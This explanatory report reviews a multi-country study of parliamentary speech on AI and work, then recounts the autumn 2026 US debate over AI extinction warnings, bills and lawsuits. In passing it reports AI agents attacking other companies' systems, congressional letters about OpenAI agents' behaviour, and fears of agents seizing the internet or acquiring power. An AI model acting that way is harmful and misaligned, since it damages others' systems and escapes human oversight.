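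## What parties in 33 parliaments said about AI and work, 2023 to April 2026

Parliamentary records attach a name, a date and usually a party to every speech, so they can show whether warnings about AI come from one political camp or from all of them. Press studies that don't record the speaker can't show this. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) uses such records to compare parties in 33 countries on what AI means for work. Earlier research on automation focused on how governments compensate or retrain the people who lose from it. Chueri and Törnberg expected parties to argue more about the technology itself, and whether to speed up its adoption or restrain it.

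### From 1.5 million speeches to 5,317

Chueri and Törnberg began with 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026, excluding procedural remarks and anything said by the chair. They searched these speeches using dictionaries of words for AI, automation and algorithms in many languages, and found 19,411 candidates, about 1.3 per cent of the total. They kept the dictionaries broad because a later step could remove irrelevant speeches but not recover missed ones.

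Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model then read each candidate in its original language and kept the 5,317 that connected AI to work. Of these, 3,076 made a direct connection, for instance to wages, skills or control over workers. The rest made a looser one, for instance in a remark about productivity.

The model also coded what each speaker thought AI meant for work (threat, opportunity or both) and what the speaker wanted done. Chueri and Törnberg allowed four responses:

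- **Enablement and investment:** help for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, a national AI strategy.
- **Regulation and restriction:** safeguards, rights for workers, bans, taxes on robots.
- **Training:** reskilling, education, lifelong learning.
- **Compensation:** income support, redistribution, shorter working hours, a basic income.

The model had to base every code on an explicit claim in the speech. It was not told the speaker's party family or whether the party was in government, though it could probably have inferred these in many cases, because politicians often mention their own party.

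One person coded 538 speeches by hand as a test. The model agreed with that person on relevance in 97.8 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.947. The published rates are consistent with the person marking 161 speeches as relevant and the model marking 159, with 154 in common. About 30 per cent of the test speeches were relevant, close to the 27 per cent among the candidate speeches, which suggests that they were drawn from the candidate speeches. If so, the test cannot measure how many relevant speeches the dictionaries missed.

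A second person coded another 190 speeches, chosen because they were difficult. Kappa fell to 0.679, which still indicates substantial agreement.

On the first set, the F1 scores for the frames were 0.89 for diagnosis and 0.88 for response. These scores pool all the frames. If compensation came up as often as it does overall, the 154 speeches would contain only three or four mentions of it, too few to test that code. The harder set was chosen to include more of the rare responses, and its F1 score for response was 0.83.

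### Attention and diagnosis

Candidate speeches rose from 1.06 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in the first four months of 2026. The share of those speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Speeches about AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from 0.19 to 0.57 per cent, which is still only about one speech in 175.

Party families gave the subject similar amounts of attention but said very different things about it. Estimated attention was highest among liberals and lowest among greens and the radical left, with wide overlaps between them.

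| Party family | AI as a threat to work | AI as an opportunity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often than opportunity | Less often than threat | Regulation and enablement about level |
| Social democrats | About as often as opportunity | About as often as threat | Enablement and investment |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives, radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Enablement and investment |

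The percentages in a row can add up to more than 100 because a speech can contain both frames. If a politician says that AI will eliminate some jobs and create better ones, the speech counts in both columns. Since the table covers only speeches with at least one clear diagnosis, the excess over 100 is roughly the share that contains both. For the parties on the right, that share is between an eighth and a fifth.

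These figures are estimates from a multilevel model. For each party in each year, the model uses the number of speeches that contain a frame and the number that could have contained it. It assumes that the party's chance of using the frame depends on the year, the country, the party family and the party itself. If nearly everyone in one parliament praises AI, the model accounts for the fact that a green party there that does so in 70 per cent of its speeches is cautious by local standards. A party with 200 speeches also affects the result far more than a party with three.

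The model needs this help because the 936 parties in the corpus, counted separately in each country, gave on average fewer than six speeches each on AI and work in more than three years. The model also assumes that belonging to a party family has the same effect in every country, so it cannot show whether, say, Danish and Chilean social democrats disagree for reasons other than their countries' general outlook. The comparison leaves out about 14 per cent of the speeches, whose speakers were outside the seven families or belonged to parties that Chueri and Törnberg could not classify confidently.

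The "threat" category is also broader than its name suggests. Chueri and Törnberg used software to sort the threat speeches by content and found that 53.1 per cent concerned lost jobs and incomes, 19.5 per cent control over workers, 14.8 per cent falling behind in the AI economy and 12.5 per cent missing skills. Speakers who fear falling behind probably want more AI, as with the European warnings about scarce computing power.

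### Enablement, regulation and very little compensation

Enablement and investment made up 55.2 per cent of all responses mentioned, regulation and restriction 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent and compensation 2.3 per cent. These are shares of mentions, not of speeches, so they add up to 100 apart from rounding.

Speakers who called AI a threat mostly wanted regulation, while those who called it an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted policies to enable it. Chueri and Törnberg conclude that much of the conflict is over whether AI is a threat or an opportunity. The coding could account for some of the link between speakers' views of AI and the policies they wanted, since the same model coded both in each speech and might have coded a call for rules as a sign of perceived threat. Requiring an explicit claim should limit that.

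How rare compensation appears depends partly on how it is defined. Older research often counts retraining as help for people who lose out. Counting all training together with compensation gives 22.9 per cent of responses, slightly more than regulation. This overstates the help, because less than half of the training mentions were about reskilling employees, and the rest were about schools, researchers and AI specialists. Counting only reskilling and compensation gives about 12 per cent.

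Chueri and Törnberg also say that speakers who wanted compensation rarely proposed remedies specific to AI, such as robot taxes. But they classify robot taxes as regulation, so a speech that proposed one would not normally appear under compensation. Even so, with only about 125 mentions of compensation in 33 parliaments, moving a few proposals between the two categories would hardly change the result.

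Rules aimed mainly at protecting workers made up about 40 per cent of the regulation category and only about 9 per cent of all responses. Within the category, 27.2 per cent concerned safeguards against job losses, and 13.0 per cent concerned limits on management by algorithm, human oversight and protection for platform workers. The largest part, 36.1 per cent, concerned copyright and the protection of artists and the media. The remaining 23.7 per cent concerned regulation compatible with innovation, which some speakers may have wanted so that adoption could continue.

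Enablement was a similarly broad category that included public investment and the use of AI in public services, which the left can support as easily as the right. This helps explain why social democrats mostly favoured enablement even though they spoke of threat as often as opportunity. Any party could support training, since one could want it to speed up the adoption of AI and another to protect people from AI's effects.

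These codes do not record whom a statement addresses. A minister who announces an investment and an opposition member who demands one are both coded as enablement, and a call for employers to consult their staff gets the same code as a call for parliament to require this. The codes also do not record who would benefit, so the data do not distinguish rules that would help musicians from rules that would help the companies that own their recordings.

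### Why the radical right sounds like the mainstream right

Radical-right parties mostly describe AI as an opportunity, although they would seem to have good reason to warn workers about it. Several studies have linked exposure to automation with support for these parties, and *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* extends the finding to AI, using survey data from 26 European countries.

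Chueri and Törnberg argue that parties fit a new subject into the language they already use. The radical right talks about national strength, sovereignty and the danger of falling behind other countries. This language suits a call to adopt AI quickly better than a call for stronger unions and workplace rules. When these parties address economic insecurity, they tend to blame immigration or an elite they portray as treacherous.

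This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it directly. If it is right, radical-right politicians should talk about national competitiveness more than liberals or conservatives do, but the published breakdown of topics combines all the parties, so it cannot show whether they do. A simpler explanation is that many radical-right parties share the mainstream right's dislike of business regulation. In either case the position could change, because a party that now praises national AI companies could easily turn against foreign ones if voters started to blame them for lost jobs.

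### Government and opposition

Governing parties were somewhat more likely to call AI an opportunity and to favour enabling it, while opposition parties leaned towards calling it a threat and favouring regulation. The difference remains after adjusting for party family, country and year. This is not surprising, because ministers have to defend the national AI strategy and the economy's performance.

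However, this comparison is between different parties and does not follow the same party in and out of office. Tracking parties that changed roles during the period, such as Britain's Labour Party, which entered government in July 2024, would better test how holding office changes what a party says.

The party-family estimates do not adjust for whether a party is in government. Radical-left parties seldom govern, so being in opposition may explain some of their pessimism. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because radical-right parties are often in opposition too, and they sound like the mainstream right.

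In *Towards a Shared Prosperity in an Age of Intelligent Machines*, a dissertation covering 24 European parliaments from 2015 to 2022, Procházka (2026) found that government status mattered much more than ideology in whether speakers supported policies. A language model judged whether speakers supported or opposed particular policies, including robot taxes, progressive taxation, a universal basic income and reskilling. Speakers from governing parties were 35 to 37 percentage points more likely to support each of these four. Each step to the right on an 11-point ideology scale changed the likelihood of support by about one point at most, so moving from one end to the other would change it by about 10 at most.

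The two studies disagree less than these numbers suggest, because they measured different things. Procházka measured support for policies, and the policy before a parliament usually comes from the government. Left and right have long disagreed about progressive taxation, yet the 22,968 speeches on it showed essentially no left-right difference until Procházka controlled for whether a party was in government, and only a small one afterwards. The model may have measured support for the government's bill more than support for progressive taxation itself. Many of those speeches presumably had nothing to do with AI. Chueri and Törnberg studied what parties say AI means for workers, and a party can keep that view when it enters or leaves government.

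Procházka's results support coding diagnosis and response separately. Tone and position were opposed in 8,628 speeches, and in 8,425 of these the speaker supported something in a negative tone. The mismatch was greatest on subjects such as deepfakes and cybersecurity, where politicians warn of dangers to argue for a measure.

### Differences between countries

The parliaments of Taiwan and Singapore devoted the largest share of their speeches to AI and work. Speakers in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among those who most often saw a threat, while speakers in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany saw an opportunity far more often than a threat. Enablement was the most common main response in most countries, and compensation was rare almost everywhere. Leaving out Taiwan and Singapore did not change the overall pattern.

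The ranking of countries is much less reliable than the comparison of party families. A country needed only 25 speeches with a clear main diagnosis to be included. If 15 of 25 speeches describe a threat, the share is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 19 points. The country figures also do not adjust for which parties sit in each parliament. Attention to AI is hard to compare across countries too, because a long speech has more chances to mention AI than a short interruption, and parliaments record their debates differently.

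How optimistic German politicians sound about AI seems to depend on the subject. Goldmann, in *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, coded about 1,400 narratives by hand in documents from the Bundestag and the European Parliament. In preliminary results, the most common narrative in both was a "story of control", in which AI brings problems that policy can manage. The next most common was a story of improvement in the European Parliament but a story of decline in the Bundestag. This seems to conflict with Chueri and Törnberg's finding of optimism in Germany. However, Goldmann's German documents go back to 2018 and cover AI in general, and politicians who are hopeful about jobs may well worry about surveillance or disinformation.

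The optimism is easier to confirm in northern Europe. According to AlphaGalileo's *Hardly any politicians ask critical questions about artificial intelligence*, the researcher Malmborg examined political documents and debates in the EU, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland and found broad agreement that AI is beneficial and that Europe must invest to catch up with China and the United States. Chueri and Törnberg's results suggest, however, that the radical left does ask critical questions about AI and work, though few others do.

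### Warnings of extinction in the British parliament

Chueri and Törnberg did not count existential-risk claims. A speech about machines escaping human control would probably be among their candidate speeches, but the next step would remove it unless it also concerned work. That step removed 14,094 speeches, 73 per cent of the candidates, before frames were coded.

The corpus also excludes committees and upper houses, where politicians have discussed the subject at length. It covers only full sittings of lower houses and single-chamber parliaments. Bernie Sanders, whose warning about nearly 100 million American jobs opens Chueri and Törnberg's article, is a senator, so his Senate speeches are not in their data. China is not in the sample.

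No published study appears to have counted existential-risk claims in the British parliament either. The closest is the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, which used software to group sentences about AI by vocabulary. It covers 1,025 speeches from 2015 to July 2022 and 501 from December 2022 to April 2024. A group about risks appeared only in the later set, around the time of the AI Safety Summit. But the earlier set includes any speech that mentioned AI, while the later one comes from debates with AI in the title, where members are more likely to discuss risk at length. The software also had to sort the earlier sentences into four groups, so it could have put a few warnings in a group about a larger subject. The study does not separate extinction from other risks or compare parties.

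The warnings have come up in individual debates at Westminster. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) records that Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety that day in Westminster Hall, where MPs debate without voting. Mohamed quoted Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the 2023 extinction statement, and denied that this was scaremongering. A Conservative MP acknowledged that others had spoken of existential risk but spoke mainly about public services and defence, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025).

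The following month, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked in the House of Lords what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) shows that he began by thanking ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support.

ControlAI had also collected signatures from 125 British legislators by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by members of a group that works with ControlAI. Of these legislators, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7 per cent of the 650 MPs had signed. Roughly half of the politicians who met the campaigners, and had not supported them before, went on to sign, so the total depends heavily on how many meetings ControlAI could arrange.

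The signatures are hard to code because the statement mentions the risk of extinction only when reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for action on it. Its own claims are that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce binding rules for the most powerful AI. A strict coder would record a security claim with a demand for regulation.

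Support for these claims does not seem to split along party lines in the way Chueri and Törnberg found for work. In March 2026, 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru backed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. They included John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. One possible reason is that rules to protect workers impose costs on employers, whom conservative parties usually defend, whereas extinction would kill every party's voters.

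But ControlAI deliberately sought support from every party, so its list would look mixed even if most Conservatives thought the idea was absurd. A fairer test would count such warnings in all speeches about AI, including speeches by members no campaigner has met. A good place to start would be the 14,094 speeches that Chueri and Törnberg set aside.

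## Extinction warnings in headlines and politics, September to December 2026

In September 2026, claims that AI could kill everyone led television news in the United States. Before then, they had been a small part of news coverage and had rarely come up in Congress. Within five days that September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, colleagues still at the company agreed with him, and its chief executive called on the industry to slow down. Legislators from both parties wanted new rules, while President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax.

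### A bill, a resignation and an essay

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Offenders could face 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, compares this penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

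The announcement warned of companies losing control of their technology but did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill three weeks later, on 23 September, Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity" and Casar said superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. They were now making a different public argument for nearly the same demands.

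Jacob Coxon announced on X late on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press were frightened in private.

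Coxon's claim was partly about what other people believed, so they could confirm or deny it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. These replies are good evidence that some insiders held such fears, but weaker evidence of how many did, since colleagues who disagreed had less reason to post.

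On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because AI agents had attacked other companies' systems that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be catastrophic but far short of extinction.

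Amodei was much more specific than his employees about who should act. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, he wanted democratic governments to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said "pacing" did not mean halting. He thought the pause others proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

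Amodei discussed extinction more directly on television. CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him whether he honestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but that the chance of things going wrong was not that high, according to a Fox News column that Formosa Deportiva carries in Spanish. "Not that high" could mean 1 per cent or 10, so the interview does not show whether he shared Hubinger's estimate. Interviewers can also shape the data, because a coder would record an existential-risk claim here even though Cooper prompted it.

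Sam Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither response endorsed the whole plan. A discourse network that linked Musk to every proposal in the essay would overstate his agreement, just as it would overstate a signatory's agreement if it linked them to every claim in an open letter.

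### What was new about the warnings

Insiders had said much the same before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-related exit or mass statement at the leading companies since 2023. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's had drawn more than 150 million by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026), about 25 times as many as Leike's. Lichtenberg at one point treats each view as a separate account, but one account can produce many views.

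The main change in speakers was that current AI company employees addressed the public directly. In July, employees had signed an appeal asking the government to help pace AI, but they were hardly bypassing their employers, because OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic signed it too. Hubinger and Marks posted under their own names before Amodei published his essay, and Hubinger said openly that his employer lacked a plan.

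Coders would have to decide whether such a person speaks for the company. Under the rule that Koopmans and colleagues use for politicians, that depends on the role a journalist mentions. Employee and company are easily conflated, as in Newport's headline *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which presents one employee's post as an act of the whole company.

ABC's evening news anchor, David Muir, made a different kind of mistake when he attributed the warning of a greater than 10 per cent chance to "a former AI researcher". The figure appears to be Hubinger's, and he had not quit. Anyone coding claims from the broadcast would miss that the estimate came, unusually, from a researcher still in his job.

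Lichtenberg attributes the size of the reaction partly to public anger at data centres. In February and March 2026, several polls found majority opposition to them for the first time, so Coxon had a more receptive audience than Leike. Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. A true warning can spread that way as easily as a false one. Both explanations are plausible, but the summer's incidents, which came between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, may have mattered more than either factor.

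### The response from legislators

Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings by company staff, and included legislators who did not often push hard on AI rules. Democrats led the calls for regulation, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them.

Members of Congress asked for different things. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked House Speaker Mike Johnson for a special session on AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent letters demanding answers from OpenAI about its agents' behaviour. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said that Washington needed "to wake up and take this seriously", which calls for attention but not for any particular rule.

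Ted Cruz, who had repeatedly raised the danger of losing to China at a 2025 hearing, now called the risk "scary as hell". He said he was working on a bill with Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. But Rozen reports that Thune was already working on the legislation in July, so the resignation can't have prompted the bill, though it may have sped it up.

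Few of these statements would count as existential-risk claims. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote about security failures that had already happened, and Kelly's remark did not say what the danger was. Counting every response to Coxon as an extinction warning would greatly overstate how many members of Congress had given one. It is also hard to judge how many legislators were really new to the subject, because Rozen names only about ten of Congress's 535 voting members.

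Some critics thought Congress was still doing far too little. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen asking why Congress was not listening to the people who build AI systems. Another critic noted that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months.

Politicians elsewhere took up the warnings. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that the European Union wanted global rules.

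### Trump's dismissal and Sacks's charge

When reporters asked Trump on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." He worried instead that America might fail to "win AI". Four days later, in a series of posts quoted in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

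Trump grouped the warnings with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes this as rewriting a long debate about AI's dangers in the partisan language of Trump's movement. But Trump was also disagreeing with Republicans such as Cruz, so the argument did not divide neatly between the parties.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, questioned the companies' motives. The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'* reports that he told them to "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves instead of seeking government help, and doubted that their reasons were "purely altruistic". In the Fox News column, he said they would face huge legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. This charge is more specific than the familiar one that extinction warnings advertise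 a product or keep out competitors.

Sacks may well be right about liability, but a company that fears lawsuits can also sincerely fear what its product might do. His advice that Anthropic should slow down on its own also does not answer Amodei's argument. Amodei had already committed Anthropic to the first step, and he wanted government help because agreements between competitors can break competition law.

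On motives, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But if the rules really would ruin the companies, self-interest is a poor explanation for why their leaders ask for them. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, sided with Trump and considered the alarm excessive.

The main claims from these eleven days look like this in a claims file:

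| Claimant and date | Form | Asked to act | Criticised | What AI means | What should be done | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Announcement of a bill | Congress | AI companies | A technology escaping control | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI | Humanity |
| Coxon, 8 September | Posts on X | Nobody named | Anthropic, OpenAI | Possible death of everyone by 2030 | Nothing specific | Everyone |
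| Hubinger, 9 September | Reply on X | Nobody | Nobody directly | More than a 10% chance of extinction | Nothing stated | Humanity, by implication |
| Hawley, 9 September | Letter | OpenAI | OpenAI | A product its maker tested recklessly | Disclose what happened | The American people |
| Amodei, 12 September | Essay | AI companies and governments | No single company | Great benefits and a danger of losing control | Slow down, admit evaluators, coordinate | Humanity |
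| Sacks, 12 September | Post on X | AI companies | AI companies | A legal liability for its makers | Companies should slow down by themselves | None stated |
| Trump, 14 September | Posts on Truth Social | Nobody | AI leaders, Democrats | A race America is winning | No new controls | America |

The two posts that did most to start the argument contained no call to action. Giugni's strict rule would probably exclude Hubinger's forecast from the file, and might allow Coxon's posts only because he also accused two companies of irresponsibility. The file would then include responses to an extinction warning but omit the warning.

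Forlini criticised Coxon for not saying what the public was supposed to do. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* took him to be arguing that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. EURYKA's coders may enter an implied addressee, and here they could reasonably choose governments. Coxon was more specific later in the month, when he told Fox News that Trump could make "a good solid deal with China".

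### Press critics on the left and the right

The journalist Karl Bode attacked the coverage from the left in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), arguing that reporters had repeated claims for which insiders offered no evidence. Bode made the familiar charges that such claims distract the public and help companies get protectionist laws, and added that they let news companies attract readers without challenging powerful people.

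Bode is right that Coxon's posts supplied little evidence that outsiders could check, and Axios likewise called the warnings impossible to validate. But Bode also accuses Coxon of claiming that software had become sentient, as does Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026), a satirical piece from the left. Coxon's widely quoted posts do not mention sentience. They predict systems that can "hack anything" and acquire power and resources, which a machine might do without being sentient.

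Bode and Wonkette also mock Coxon for having spent only four months at Anthropic, which is accurate but leaves out most of his three years in the industry. The short stay is part of his answer to the charge of self-interest, because employees had to stay six months before they owned any shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). But he still held a stake in OpenAI, so his finances did not entirely rule out self-interest.

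Conservative critics objected to many of the same broadcasts for different reasons. Fox News' column *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) accused the main television networks of offering "forecasts, not facts". It quoted NBC's Savannah Guthrie opening a programme with "Doomsday warning!" and asking a guest how worried people should be. The guest, a magazine journalist, said "extremely worried".

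Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, went further and suggested that the media had launched a campaign for rules that would favour the AI industry. Bonilla writes for the conservative site NewsBusters. Two weeks later its managing editor, Curtis Houck, also criticised CBS. In *We Are DOOMED*, Houck (2026) accused ABC and CBS of a meltdown over a White House summit on AI that had produced no regulations.

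Critics on both sides accused journalists of helping AI companies get favourable laws, but disagreed about why. Bode says news companies protect wealth and power, while Bonilla blames an "elitist" media that spreads hysteria. A Fox News columnist, whose column Formosa Deportiva carries, made a third criticism, that journalists could not judge the danger because the experts disagreed. The columnist did not think most of the media had joined the pessimists, and favoured some federal regulation. The columnist also noted that the *Washington Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI and that the *New York Times* is suing the company.

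Some journalists defended taking the warnings seriously. Axios replied that its reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened, and that ignoring people who had seen unreleased models would be reckless. This is a reasonable case for reporting the claims, but not for opening a programme with "Doomsday warning!"

The examples from NBC and ABC show that some prominent coverage was alarming, but not how common such coverage was. They are a handful of clips chosen by conservative critics of liberal bias, so they are not a representative sample. View counts don't show how common it was either, because they measure attention to a post rather than what newspapers and broadcasters reported. No coded study of the wave appears to exist yet. The most recent data in the existing coded studies, Chueri and Törnberg's parliamentary speeches,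 end in April 2026.

The wave of warnings immediately entered one set of statistics, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which has an entry titled *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

### A lawsuit over calls to slow down

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

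Amodei had presented these statements as a service to humanity, but the subscribers treated them as a harm to customers. A claims file would list the form as a legal action, the addressee as a court and the beneficiary as people who pay for chatbots. The case also makes Sacks's advice look less simple, since companies that slowed down together without government permission could expect similar claims. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

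The claims in a lawsuit are only allegations, and several executives can agree in public without having made a deal. Altman and Musk had replied to a public essay.

### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence broadly, including any system that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that could disempower humanity. This threshold is much lower than that of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which concerned only AI far better than people at nearly everything. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban could arguably cover a product already on sale.

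Employees of AI companies, including the OpenAI researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, said that an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Scholz was not speaking for Google DeepMind, and the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

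The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban AI superintelligence, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Casar responded that superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump "says he wants to encourage it".

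Trump was apparently using "superintelligence" for all AI, while Casar meant machines more capable than people. A discourse network would still record a direct conflict over superintelligence. The two men disagree about regulation, but their statements do not show that Trump wants to build the kind of system Casar would ban.

An executive order of 29 September made the new name official. The order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* The same day, companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

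The name makes it harder to collect texts by keyword. Zai and colleagues found their articles by searching for "artificial intelligence", a search that would now miss some American government documents. Searching for "super intelligence" would find those documents, but would also mix routine notices about office software with warnings about the end of human control. Counts of the term before and after September 2026 will not be comparable unless coders read the texts.

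### The midterm campaign

Warnings about AI reached Congress two months before the November 2026 elections. Barack Obama urged Democratic candidates to make AI regulation central to their programmes, and Casar wanted the superintelligence ban to be a priority if Democrats regained control of Congress. Possible presidential candidates for 2028 also published plans. Johnson, the Republican Speaker, rejected an emergency session because he thought hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race to China.

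Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the election season. The timing is weak evidence for this. Coxon resigned shortly before an election, but also after a summer of alarming incidents, and he praised Trump on Fox News.

Voters seem to have worried more about other effects of AI than about extinction. The Indian Express article *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) lists new data centres, jobs and children's education as campaign issues. In a poll by the Associated Press and the NORC research centre, 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, said AI was consistently among the top issues voters raised with him, but did not say which of its dangers they mentioned. The campaign issues fit the message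 tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which arguments about extinction persuaded people less than arguments about jobs.

Democrats won the elections. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors feared the result would slow data centre construction. Those fears are at most indirect evidence of what moved voters, and they don't suggest that extinction warnings decided many votes.

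### Anthropic's critics and its second essay

The warnings continued after September. In *TIME*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligent AI kills all humans at 50 per cent, according to Newsroom America (2026). His claim came from outside the companies whose motives Sacks had questioned.

On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Company heads, including Anthropic's Amodei, had backed the organisation's 2023 statement, a single sentence that criticised nobody.

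The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its words even if they disagreed about whether AI might kill anyone. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, but that total is weak evidence of how many feared extinction.

At the end of the month, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay went beyond the evaluators he had promised in September, and it weakens Bode's claim that nobody was slowing down. But its effect may be very small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

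In September, Trump said that AI needed no guardrail except himself. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.
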